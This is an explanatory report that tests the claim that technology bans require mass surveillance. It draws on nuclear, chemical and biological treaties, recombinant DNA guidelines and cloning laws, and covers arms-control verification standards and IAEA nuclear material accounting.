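# How past technology restraint regimes were enforced without mass surveillance

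## The claim that a ban needs a surveillance state, and five bans to test it on

A restraint regime is the set of laws, treaties, rules and norms that stop people from developing, spreading or using a technology. Governments have built several since the Second World War. Most states have promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, and nearly all have renounced biological and chemical ones. In the 1970s American biologists worked under federal rules on which genes they could splice into which organisms, and dozens of countries now make it a crime to clone a human being. Critics of giving up dangerous technologies have argued that only a state that watches and controls everyone could enforce a ban. This argument, the totalitarianism objection, includes a factual claim about enforcement that one can check against past bans.

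### Joy's proposal and the replies

A well-known version of the objection arose in a dispute among technologists. In April 2000, Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, argued in the *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us* that genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building devices molecule by molecule) and robotics would let small groups do the kind of damage that once only a government could do (Joy 2000). He wrote that nuclear weapons had required rare raw materials and closely guarded information, and that biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to require large-scale work, whereas the new technologies would require neither large facilities nor rare materials. Joy proposed "relinquishment", by which he meant that people should stop developing the technologies that are too dangerous and accept limits on the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

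Joy sketched a plan for enforcement. He took biological arms control as his model and wanted to extend it "on an unprecedented scale", to computer networks as well as physical sites. This was an awkward choice, since the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. He argued that verification gets harder the more forbidden work resembles legitimate work, and that most of the work in these fields would be commercial. Companies would therefore need new protection for their intellectual property before they could tolerate the necessary openness. Scientists and engineers would adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath and would blow the whistle on violations, even if they suffered greatly for it. Joy conceded that people would lose some privacy and expected them to resist.

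Joy also knew that people had feared an overly powerful enforcer long before his own proposal. In 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal report, on which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer worked, recommended that nations hand their nuclear weapons work to an international agency. Joy quotes the historian Richard Rhodes, who credited the report with finding a way to prevent a secret arms race "without resorting to armed world government". The United States presented a version of it, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations that June, but the plan was never adopted.

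Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist whose conversation first made Joy worry, shared his fears but rejected his remedy. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, predicted that banning any broad field would push the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on deadly expertise. Kurzweil (2003), in *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, added a political objection. He told the Committee on Science of the US House of Representatives that nanotechnology was advancing on hundreds of fronts at once, and that nobody could give it up without giving up essentially all technology, which would take a "Brave New World totalitarian scenario".

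The philosopher Max More was harsher. He was president of Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation (transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits), which published his reply, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), within weeks of Joy's essay. More dismissed voluntary relinquishment as a utopian fantasy and wrote that coercive enforcement would turn it into a "frightening dystopia". He pointed out that the world had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons technology, though it is terrifying and relatively easy to detect, and asked how anyone could stop every company, government and hidden group from working on things that are harder to see. He also claimed that relinquishment would in practice bring authoritarian control and still fail, but left that argument for a separate response. More (2006) later quoted Joy's passage on verification and called it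 terrifying, while admitting that it left a lot to the imagination.

It did, and so did the replies. Neither man described the police state that he expected, or compared it with the inspectors and regulators who were already enforcing bans at the time. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom later gave the underlying worry a more general form, as the vulnerable world hypothesis.)

### The argument in steps

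Set out plainly, the objection runs:

1. A ban on a technology works only if somebody enforces it.
2. Enforcement that works must watch everyone.
3. So a ban that works is totalitarian.

Kurzweil's prediction about underground work and More's prediction about authoritarian control together pose a dilemma. Under a lenient ban, the work continues in secret, and preventing that would require monitoring everywhere. The way out, if there is one, is a ban that enforcers can uphold by monitoring only a few places.

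Step 1 is open to doubt, because people sometimes leave a technology alone out of disgust, or because it costs too much or does too little for them. The conclusion also depends on the assumption that a state which watches everyone is totalitarian. Kurzweil does not seem to have believed this without qualification. In his 2000 reply, he recommended computer-assisted surveillance by law enforcement as one protection among several, and said that intelligence agencies were already using automated word spotting on a substantial flow of telephone calls. He treated this as a hard problem of balancing privacy against safety, rather than as totalitarianism of the *Brave New World* kind.

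But step 2 is the empirical premise, and the argument depends mostly on it. The best reason to believe it comes from Joy's account of the new technologies. If anyone can build the thing at home from ordinary supplies, then anyone might be building it, and an enforcer who watches only some people will miss the rest. By the same reasoning, the premise should fail when every builder must go through a chokepoint, meaning a scarce material, machine or supplier, because the enforcer can watch the chokepoint and ignore the people who never come near it. The premise therefore has two versions, one about every ban and one about bans on technologies without chokepoints, and evidence against the broader version may not refute the narrower one.

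People who borrow Kurzweil's language tend to omit a further limit on his position, which is that he accepted what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. One example was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, under which engineers would forgo devices able to copy themselves in a natural environment. Another was a rule that any self-copying device must fetch its instructions from a secure central server, so that whoever runs the server can stop the copying. Kurzweil said he disagreed with Joy about the "granularity" of what people should give up. Nearly all historical bans are fine-grained. They forbid nuclear weapons, for example, but permit nuclear power. They therefore provide considerable evidence about the claim that bans in general need a surveillance state, but much less about a ban on all nanotechnology.

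### Mass surveillance and targeted monitoring

In this report, mass surveillance means routinely collecting information about a whole population, without suspicion of particular people. Targeted monitoring means watching only named facilities, materials, transactions or licensed people. Without this distinction, any inspection would count as a step towards a surveillance state.

Human rights lawyers make a similar but slightly different distinction. Emmerson (2014), the official responsible for human rights in counter-terrorism, examined mass digital surveillance for the UN General Assembly in *Report of the Special Rapporteur*. According to The Intercept's *UN Investigator Report Condemns Mass Surveillance* (2014), his central distinction was that targeted surveillance, unlike mass surveillance, depends on prior suspicion of a person or organisation.

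That test suits wiretaps but works poorly for arms inspections. A meat inspector visits every slaughterhouse without suspecting anyone, and learns nothing about what people cook at home. Nuclear and chemical inspectors mostly work the same way. They make routine visits without needing suspicion, but only to a short list of sites whose operators chose to handle something dangerous. Whether the objection holds depends on how many people the enforcers watch, and whether an ordinary person can avoid being watched by staying out of the business.

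The line between targeted and bulk collection is blurry. The National Research Council's *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015) examined a US presidential directive that defines bulk collection as gathering large quantities of data without "discriminants", such as specific identifiers or search terms. The directive explains "discriminant" only by example, so it defines neither bulk nor targeted collection precisely. Technology bans can have the same problem. A register of everyone who buys one rare machine is clearly targeted, but a register of everyone who buys a common chemical is less clearly so, and it gets closer to mass surveillance as more chemicals are added.

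Because of cases like this, it helps to put the same four questions to every regime:

- **Whom do the enforcers watch?** The answer could be a few hundred plants, or everyone with a telephone.
- **What do they collect?** Weighing plutonium intrudes on private life far less than recording conversations.
- **Who does the checking?** It may be an international agency, the police, a funding body or a committee of colleagues.
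- **What happens to violators?** They may lose a grant, go to prison or, where the violator is a state, face sanctions or bombs.

The last question is there because the objection is about control as well as surveillance, and a regime can watch very few people and still treat them brutally.

### Five regimes

Joy cited the treaties against weapons of mass destruction as evidence that relinquishment was possible, while More cited the spread of nuclear weapons as evidence that it was not. In the same essay, More complained that President Clinton and other leaders had moved to ban human cloning without thinking clearly. Their arguments already drew on four of the five cases below. The remaining case, the rules on recombinant DNA, is a ban that scientists helped design for themselves.

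The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets five states keep their existing nuclear weapons and commits every other member never to acquire any, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention does the same for toxic chemicals, also bans their use as weapons, and requires members to destroy their stocks. Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA, often from different species. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines on this work when some biologists feared that it might accidentally create a new disease. Reproductive cloning means making a child who is a genetic copy of an existing person, usually by moving the nucleus of a body cell into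 an egg whose own nucleus has been removed and implanting the embryo in a womb.

| Regime | Date | What it forbids | Who must comply | Who checks | Main means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Opened 1968, in force 1970 | Acquiring nuclear weapons, for states without them; helping others to acquire them, for states with them | Member states | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Material accounting, inspections, export controls, referral to the UN Security Council |
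| Biological Weapons Convention | Opened 1972, in force 1975 | Developing, producing or stockpiling biological and toxin weapons | Member states | No standing inspectorate; members watch one another | National laws, consultation, complaints to the Security Council |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Opened 1993, in force 1997 | Developing, producing, stockpiling or using chemical weapons | Member states and, through national law, their firms and citizens | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Declarations, inspections, supervised destruction, limits on trade |
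| NIH recombinant DNA guidelines | 1976, with many later revisions | At first, the experiments that looked most hazardous; others outside set levels of containment | Institutions that take NIH money for such work | Local biosafety committees and the NIH | Review of experiments, loss of funding |
| Bans on human reproductive cloning | National laws from 1990 on, most of them after the cloning of Dolly the sheep | Creating or implanting a cloned embryo in order to produce a child | Everyone in the country; in practice, fertility clinics and embryo laboratories | Licensing bodies where they exist, police and prosecutors | Criminal penalties, licences, professional refusal |

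The five bans make a useful test because their likely violators range from a government with a large budget and an industrial site, under the NPT, to a doctor with a microscope and a willing patient, under the cloning bans. If enforcement works only by watching everyone, bans on small-scale work should be the hardest to enforce without mass surveillance, because no reactor or factory reveals that work.

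The five are not a random sample of technologies, though. Governments tend to sign bans they think they can accept, and a technology that looked impossible to police may never have reached the treaty stage. The sample is therefore somewhat biased against the claim that a ban needs a surveillance state.

### What would count as evidence

If a ban held for decades while its enforcers watched only facilities, materials, transactions and licensed people, that would count against the claim that a ban needs a surveillance state. Because the claim is about every ban, one clear case would refute it.

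Failures are harder to interpret, because a ban can fail for reasons unrelated to how many people the state watches. Inspectors may have had no right to enter the building where the cheating took place, other governments may have known about the cheating and done nothing, or the country may never have signed. Wider rights of access, stronger penalties or broader membership might have helped in such cases, and none of these requires mass surveillance. A failure supports the premise only if the violation involved no facility, purchase, licence or grant that anyone could have monitored, so that watching the whole population was the only way to find the violator.

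Even then, it matters who would have done the surveillance, because under the three weapons treaties the party with the most to hide is often a government. Spying on its own citizens does not open a government's laboratories to foreigners, and may make its secrets easier to keep.

If a technology stayed unbuilt under light monitoring, the monitoring was compatible with restraint but may have contributed very little to it. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), a survey of past restraint that starts from Joy's essay, estimates that states undertook or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and finds that they abandoned most of them. Maas suspects that people underrate how often restraint happens because they remember failures of arms control better than weapons that were never built. Across his wider set of cases, the motives for restraint include fear of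 the risks and respect for treaties, but also cost, political instability and feuds between institutions. He warns that observers easily misread these motives.

The premise also depends on what "works" means. If a ban works only when it catches every violation, the premise is nearly true by definition. The same would then be true of the law against murder, but nobody calls that law useless or totalitarian because some killers escape. A fair test needs a lower standard, which specifies how large a violation enforcers must be able to catch and how soon.

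## How much cheating must be detectable: the "effective verification" standard

American and Soviet negotiators worked out a standard of this kind during the Cold War because neither government could search all of the other's territory or would let foreigners search all of its own. They gave up on certainty and asked which violations would matter and how early someone would have to detect them.

The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed for decades about verification. Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would have given up its bombs only once international control was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted the ban first and verification later. The physicist Allan Krass traced this dispute through the next four decades in *Verification: How Much Is Enough?* (1985), a book he wrote at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. His chapter *The politics of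 verification* describes how Americans saw promises without controls as empty, while the Soviets saw controls without disarmament as spying. The Soviets had a point, as President Eisenhower's 1955 "Open Skies" proposal showed. It would have let each country fly reconnaissance aircraft over the other, which would have eased fears of a surprise attack but also given the United States target information that its bombers lacked.

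### From "adequate" to "effective"

Satellites made a compromise possible. The Soviet Union at first called satellite photography illegal, then dropped its objection in 1963 without explaining why. Krass, in *Technology and politics*, suspects that Soviet officials had realised how useful their own satellites would be. Each side could now count the other's missile silos from orbit. The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in 1972, limited launchers rather than missiles or warheads. The Congressional Research Service (1982), which advises the US Congress, attributed this partly to what monitoring could detect.

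American officials called this level of checking "adequate" and openly accepted that it fell short of certainty. *SALT II*, a defence of the second SALT treaty in the CIA's files, argued that treaty monitors needed less precision than military intelligence because they had to check only the features that the treaty limited. They could also act on evidence that would not convict anyone in court. This standard rested on the view that if both sides already have thousands of warheads, a few more make no difference, so a monitor does not need to detect every one.

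Critics disputed that small violations were harmless. *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) warned that they could add up until the military balance had shifted. The Reagan administration agreed and replaced the "adequate" verification standard with an "effective" one. Dewey (1987), in *The Verification Issue*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, called the new standard more stringent and said that in practice it meant emphasizing on-site inspection.

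Paul Nitze, Reagan's senior arms control adviser, explained what "effective" verification meant at the National Press Club on 15 December 1987, a week after the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. He argued that governments sign arms treaties to limit an adversary's military capabilities, so verification must show that the adversary has not exceeded the limits "in any militarily significant way". If it has, the monitors must find out "in time to respond as necessary". His text is in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), a declassified file of speeches and press cuttings.

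At the Senate's hearings on the treaty, Nitze defined effective verification in the terms that later officials repeated. If the other side exceeded the limits in a militarily significant way, the United States would detect this early enough to respond effectively and "deny the other side the benefit of the violation". *Presidential Report to the Congress*, by the physicist David Hafemeister, quotes this definition from a 1992 Senate report. It is stricter than the standard Nitze had given at the Press Club, which asked for enough warning to respond but did not require the response to succeed.

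Nitze's "effective" verification was hardly stricter than the old standard of "adequate" verification. Krass had already written, in his *Conclusion*, that the only workable meaning of adequacy was the ability to detect militarily significant violations in time for an appropriate response. The administration had got inspectors onto Soviet soil but left the threshold for detection roughly where it was. Secretary of State James Baker tightened the standard in 1992, during the hearings on the START treaty on long-range weapons. He repeated Nitze's definition and added that verification should also reveal "patterns of marginal violations" that posed no immediate risk.

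### The arithmetic of the definition

Nitze's definition contains four quantities: the size of the smallest violation that matters, the time a violator needs to build it, the time the other side needs to respond, and the chance of detection in each period. Nitze attached no numbers to them, and the ones below are illustrative.

Suppose that 50 extra missiles would matter and that a cheating state can build 5 a month, so it needs 10 months. If the other side takes 4 months to respond, it must detect the cheating within the first 6. If its monitors have a 20% chance of noticing in any given month, the chance that they miss the cheating for six months running is 0.8^6, or about 26%. The chance of detecting it in time is therefore about 74%.

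Changing one number at a time shows which of them matter most:

| Illustrative case | Months to build | Months left for detection | Chance of detection in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10 | 6 | 74% |
| Response takes 2 months, not 4 | 10 | 8 | 83% |
| Monthly chance is 10%, not 20% | 10 | 6 | 47% |
| Violator builds 10 a month, not 5 | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| A single missile matters | 0.2 | None | Always too late |

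A violator does more damage here by doubling his speed than by halving the monitors' chance of detecting him. A government gains about as much by deciding two months sooner as by raising its monthly chance of detection from 20% to 26%.

Whether a 74% chance of detection is enough depends on how much the violator fears getting caught. A White House paper at the Reagan Library (1988) lists deterrence among the aims of INF verification, alongside timely detection. A state that stands to lose a useful treaty and start an arms race may not accept those odds, but a desperate state might.

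The calculation also assumes that each month brings an independent chance of detection, and that the violator starts from nothing. The second assumption was a problem in the INF debate because the Soviet Union might already have hidden missiles, which it would not need time to build. It declared 650 SS-20s, mobile missiles with three warheads each. According to a press report in the CIA file, the Defense Intelligence Agency believed that there were 1,000 to 1,200, while the CIA and the State Department had settled on about 700 after guessing too low the year before. Senator Jesse Helms, who opposed the treaty, claimed that the Soviets could be hiding as many as 300.

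Nitze replied that hidden missiles would not stay useful. *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented* (Belcher 1988) reports that he told the Senate no verification regime could rule out hidden missiles, but that without flight tests the Soviets would trust them less and less. He had also said at the Press Club that the missiles would need trained crews and working bases, and that the United States could detect the testing, training and upkeep. On this view, a missile matters only when it is part of a force that can fight, and the time available for detection starts when someone tries to make it part of one. William Colby, a former head of the CIA, agreed, testifying that the Soviets could hide "a single weapon, or several weapons" but not an effective force (Los Angeles Times 1988). This is a good argument about SS-20s, but it depends on the weapon needing tests and crews.

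### Satellites, inspectors and the factory gate

The SALT treaties relied on "national technical means", which are a state's own satellites, radars, listening posts and other remote sensors. The treaties never define the phrase. Krass reports that the Americans did not want to reveal their more secret sensors, and feared that an incomplete list would leave any sensors left off it unprotected. American negotiators thought the Soviets did not want to endorse US listening posts in third countries.

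Two rules protected these sensors. Neither side could interfere with the other's, and neither could deliberately conceal things in ways that impeded verification. The second rule was harder to apply. During test flights, missiles radio back measurements, known as telemetry, that help a listener work out how much a missile can carry. SALT II allowed each side to encrypt telemetry except where doing so impeded verification. Krass thought the negotiators were trying to permit encryption and protect verification at the same time. The clause led to one of the bitterest disputes of the period.

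Satellites can photograph a silo but cannot count the warheads inside it, and any large roof will hide a mobile missile. The INF Treaty therefore provided for on-site inspections. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, of which there were 859 American and 1,836 Soviet at signing. Inspectors counted the missiles, watched their destruction, confirmed that none remained, and could return to former missile sites at short notice. They also kept a permanent watch at the gate of the Votkinsk missile factory, where they could X-ray missiles as they left.

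The INF Treaty came into force on 1 June 1988. Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* reports that both countries had destroyed everything it covered by 1 June 1991. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and 825 launchers. A 1993 US government report listed six Soviet violations, which Hafemeister thinks mostly reflected sloppiness. For example, inspectors found two missiles at a base that should have been cleared of them, and the Soviets refused to allow X-rays at Votkinsk for ten days in March 1990 because they objected to the American procedures.

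Before the treaty took effect, the Soviet Union had transferred 72 SS-23 missiles, a type it was supposed to eliminate, to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. The United States first learned of them in early 1990, when East Germany announced that it was destroying its own, so monitors had missed them for about two years. Nitze had never promised that monitors would find every missile, and 72 of the shorter-range class were probably below his threshold, but the episode shows how much could sit outside the inspected sites.

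The inspections were still narrow, covering only missile bases, destruction sites and a factory gate, because both governments preferred the risk of missing a few missiles to giving the other side wider access. Nitze acknowledged that only "anytime, anywhere" inspections with no right of refusal could offer any hope of finding every missile, but said the United States did not want Soviet inspectors to have such rights on American soil. Colby had once remarked that the aircraft maker Lockheed would not like Soviet colonels walking through its secret workshops.

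### New START and what followed it

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* reports that the treaty allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year and required data exchanges twice a year. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, says the treaty also kept the old rule against interfering with national technical means and set up a joint commission to discuss problems. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) judged these checks far weaker than those of the original START treaty and warned that a party could expand its arsenal quickly.

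The United States and Russia agreed to halt inspections during the Covid-19 pandemic, and inspections never resumed. Russia rejected American efforts to restart them in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, though it promised to keep to the limits.

New START expired on 5 February 2026, and no binding limit has replaced it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Russia had offered in September 2025 to keep to the treaty's limits for another year without verification. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea but apparently never answered the offer. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, but Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* denied that any tacit understanding existed. An ninh Thủ đô's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống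 nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí* (2026) reported that the Kremlin's spokesman was still calling for urgent talks in October. In November, Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Shenzhen that they needed to reduce nuclear risks, according to Blinova's (2026) article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*. This was only a statement of intent, so for now each country has to rely on its own satellites and spies.

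### The dispute over leniency

Critics thought the "adequate" verification standard had become an excuse. Dewey argued that standards had fallen in the 1970s because American officials assumed that the mere chance of detection would deter cheating, that cheating would be irrational, that secret gains would be too small to matter, and that a joint commission would settle complaints. He considered all four assumptions refuted. In his view, the Soviets had cheated, some of the cheating was militarily significant, and they had faced almost no consequences.

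Krass thought the critics were really arguing about doctrine. People who believe a slight nuclear superiority is worth having will see danger in slight violations, and no sensor can settle that disagreement. He also argued that a standard treating every violation as equally important cannot survive the political quarrels it causes.

Stricter demands sometimes blocked useful treaties. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator in the first SALT talks, wrote that President Nixon had told him to demand on-site inspection if the Soviets proposed to ban missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Smith thought Nixon must have known that the Soviets would almost certainly refuse. Krass points out that a ban on testing such missiles would have been simple to verify from outside, but checking how many a country has deployed is extremely difficult.

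Zeal in looking for violations also produces false alarms. In 1987 Reagan accused the Soviet Union of a "likely" breach of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits the size of underground nuclear tests, although his agencies had split three to three on the question. Hafemeister, the State Department's technical lead on testing that year, recalls that the estimates of the tests' size corrected too little for the different geology of the Soviet test site. The first President Bush withdrew the charge in 1990.

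### Krasnoyarsk and the 9M729

Two actual violations show better how the standard performs. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 required early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country's territory, because one deep inside could help direct a nationwide missile defence. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was building a large early-warning radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. By Dewey's figures, it was 465 miles from the nearest border and faced inward across some 2,250 miles of Soviet land. American intelligence missed it for about 18 months because nobody had thought to look there.

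Dewey counted the radar among the militarily significant violations. Hafemeister calls it a clear-cut violation that would not have helped much to shoot down American missiles, and he seems to be right. A nationwide defence needs many interceptors as well as radars, and they would have taken years to build in plain view. But the delay in detecting the radar counts against the assumption that each month brings an independent chance of detection. If nobody is looking at a region, the chance of detection there is as close to zero in the seventeenth month as in the first.

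The 9M729 is a Russian ground-launched cruise missile that, according to the United States, could fly to ranges that the INF Treaty banned. The treaty's inspections had ended on schedule in May 2001, ten years after the last declared missile was eliminated. A former State Department official, writing in The Foreign Service Journal (2020), recalls that Washington learned of the new missile after 2010. Washington publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty in 2014. Four years later, the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) still reported little sign that Russia admitted the missile's range. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

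The Americans detected the missile even without INF inspectors, but they could not deny Russia the benefit of it, which was the requirement Nitze had added for the Senate. More inspections might have revealed the missile earlier, but it is hard to see how they would have changed Russia's mind. The strategist Fred Iklé had raised this problem in 1961, when he asked what should happen after detection. *The INF Treaty* (2019), an article in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, partly blames the treaty's rigidity and recommends more flexible ways of reviewing treaties and settling disputes.

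### When one violation is too many

Nitze could tolerate a few hidden missiles because so many other weapons would remain. In the same Press Club speech, he noted that NATO would keep about 4,000 nuclear warheads in Europe after the INF missiles were gone. A few dozen secret SS-20s would change very little against that arsenal, though they would be decisive if everyone else had disarmed.

Krass argued that deeper disarmament need not require stricter verification, since countries that trust each other enough to disarm may want less checking. He also observed that total bans are easier to verify than numerical limits, because a single sighting of a banned item proves a violation. Both points seem right, but trust between governments does not stop one of them from cheating or restrain a group that never signed, and a sighting is useful only if it comes before the harm.

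In the last row of the table, production runs at 5 missiles a month, so one missile takes six days, while a response takes four months. Better sensors would not help, because even detection on the first day would be too late. The enforcer has to respond far faster or watch for an earlier step that takes longer, which is why the IAEA ties its detection goals to quantities of nuclear material instead of finished bombs. An early step is worth watching only if it is slow and visible. Nitze's standard gives no reason to think that watching a few places would be enough for a weapon that a few people could make quickly from common supplies and that would work without tests or trained crews.

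## Counting nuclear material and inspecting the places that hold it

The slow and visible step in a nuclear weapons programme is making the explosive material. A bomb needs a few kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium (HEU, uranium with at least 20% of the isotope uranium-235), and neither can be mined in usable form. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, and raising that share takes an enrichment plant, nowadays usually a hall of centrifuges. Plutonium forms inside reactors and must be extracted from intensely radioactive spent fuel in a heavily shielded chemical plant, a process called reprocessing. Both routes normally take industrial sites, specialised equipment and years of work.

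These materials are therefore a chokepoint. The IAEA monitors them through safeguards, a system of accounting, seals, cameras and inspections that checks whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) tutorial gives the objective as "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". Nitze used the same two ideas, timeliness and significance, for missiles, but the IAEA has put numbers on them.

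### How much, and how soon

The IAEA (2024) defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which one cannot rule out the possibility of making a nuclear explosive. The threshold for plutonium is 8 kg, which allows for losses during manufacture. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg. The agency's timeliness goals for detecting diversion are based roughly on how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts.

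| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated time to make bomb parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated, unirradiated plutonium | 8 kg | Days to weeks | 1 month |
| Unirradiated HEU | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Days to weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | Up to about a year | 1 year |

The first two rows may not meet Nitze's standard. A state that took pure plutonium the day after an inspection might finish its bomb parts before the next one, leaving no time to respond.

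Some critics also think the quantities are too large. In the 1990s Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that a skilled designer could get a small nuclear explosion from about 1 kg of plutonium, and wanted the IAEA to lower its threshold to match. Defenders usually reply that the figures describe a state's first, inefficient bomb, and that bomb parts are not yet a weapon. This is reasonable for a beginner, but much less reassuring if a government has prepared everything else in advance and takes the material last.

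The IAEA's role is also limited to detection. *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?*, a paper published by NTI, points out that the agency reports non-compliance to the UN Security Council, and that enforcement is up to the Council and its member states.

### From declaration to annual conclusion

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which the NPT requires of every member without nuclear weapons, a state reports all its nuclear material to the IAEA and then reports each change. The state collects the figures from its plant operators, so it needs a national accounting office before the IAEA has anything to check. Many of these reports now go through a secure web portal used by 127 states, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

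The state also hands over the design of each nuclear plant. Inspectors compare the drawings with the building, looking for pipes or rooms that could let someone remove material unseen, and decide where to measure and where to put cameras. They prefer to start early in construction. In Finland, for example, they have been checking an underground repository for spent fuel as it is built. Madden, who evaluates safeguards at the IAEA, argues in *Viewpoint* (2026) that designers who plan for inspection early can spare operators costly refitting later.

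Operators then keep accounts for each "material balance area", a zone where they can measure whatever enters and leaves. At an ordinary power reactor, this mostly means counting fuel assemblies, which are large numbered objects that are either there or missing. Accounting is harder at plants that handle powder, liquid or gas, because some material always sticks to the equipment and every measurement is slightly wrong.

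Inspectors use seals and cameras to keep their earlier findings valid between visits. Once they have measured and sealed a container, they don't need to measure it again if the seal is intact. At the end of 2024, five facilities also had laser curtains, which detect anyone reaching into a storage area. The IAEA collects data remotely from many of its instruments, and at seven Canadian facilities it has authorised image-recognition software to help inspectors review camera footage.

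During an inspection, the inspectors compare the operator's books with what is in the building. They count items, weigh some of them, measure their radiation and send small samples to a laboratory. They don't have to measure everything. Suppose that a store holds 100 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each. Stealing a significant quantity means emptying at least four cans. An inspector who picks 44 cans at random will miss all four only about 9% of the time:

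(56 × 55 × 54 × 53) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97) ≈ 0.09

So checking fewer than half the cans gives a 91% chance of catching the theft, if the operator cannot guess which cans the inspector will choose. A thief could defeat this test by taking a little from every can, so inspectors also measure a smaller number of items more precisely.

Once a year, the IAEA puts all this together and draws a conclusion about each state.

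### The balance equation and its limits

At plants that handle loose material, the central check is a subtraction:

**material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

If a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg, ships 290 kg and ends with 506 kg, then 4 kg is unaccounted for. Someone may have stolen it, it may be in the pipes, or the scales may be slightly off. The IAEA routinely evaluates this balance at every such plant that holds or processes more than one significant quantity, and asks whether measurement error could explain the gap.

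At a big plant, measurement error can account for a lot of missing material. Japan built its Rokkasho reprocessing plant to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. At a plant handling that much, a standard error of 1% of throughput on the annual balance would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

An inspector who wants no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm has to ignore any gap smaller than 1.65 standard errors, which is 132 kg. A real loss of 132 kg would produce a measured gap above that threshold only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. For the inspector to have a 95% chance of detecting a loss, it must be another 1.65 standard errors larger. With a standard error of 80 kg, the smallest such loss is 3.3 × 80 = 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

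| Plutonium actually missing | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26% |
| 132 kg | 16.5 | 50% |
| 264 kg | 33 | 95% |

The second row shows the worrying case, in which the theft of enough plutonium for a bomb barely changes the annual accounts the inspector sees.

Marvin Miller, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a well-known calculation of this kind in 1990 and concluded that the IAEA could not meet its own detection goal at plants of this size. One remedy is to draw up the balance more often. The same plant handles about 667 kg in a month, so a 1% error is 6.7 kg, and a sudden loss of about 22 kg would be detectable within weeks. That is still nearly three significant quantities, but far less than 33.

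Critics reply that a patient violator would take a little each month. Whether monthly balances help detect this depends on the type of measurement error. Random errors partly cancel out over a year, which would lower the smallest detectable annual loss to roughly 76 kg. But a badly calibrated instrument is wrong in the same direction every month. If all the error comes from calibration, the annual figure remains 264 kg however frequent the balances are.

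The other remedies are meant to detect removal directly. Cameras and radiation detectors monitor the exits, instruments track the liquid from tank to tank, and the IAEA jointly operates a laboratory at Rokkasho so that samples do not have to be sent to Austria. The IAEA has also built instruments to measure the material inside sealed glove boxes at a nearby plant that will turn plutonium into reactor fuel. Critics answer that a camera can show that nobody opened a door, but not how much plutonium is behind it, and that it is hard to combine a camera's record with a statistical test into a single probability of detection.

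Past cases support both sides. By 1994, about 70 kg of plutonium had built up as residue in the equipment of a Japanese fuel plant at Tokai. The operator eventually dismantled equipment and recovered most of it, so it seems nobody stole enough for a bomb, but for years the measurements could not have ruled that out. At Britain's THORP reprocessing plant, a broken pipe leaked liquid containing about 160 kg of plutonium onto the floor of a sealed cell. The operator found the leak in April 2005, after about eight months. The plutonium never left the building, so a camera at the exit would correctly have shown no removal, while the accounts revealed the problem very late.

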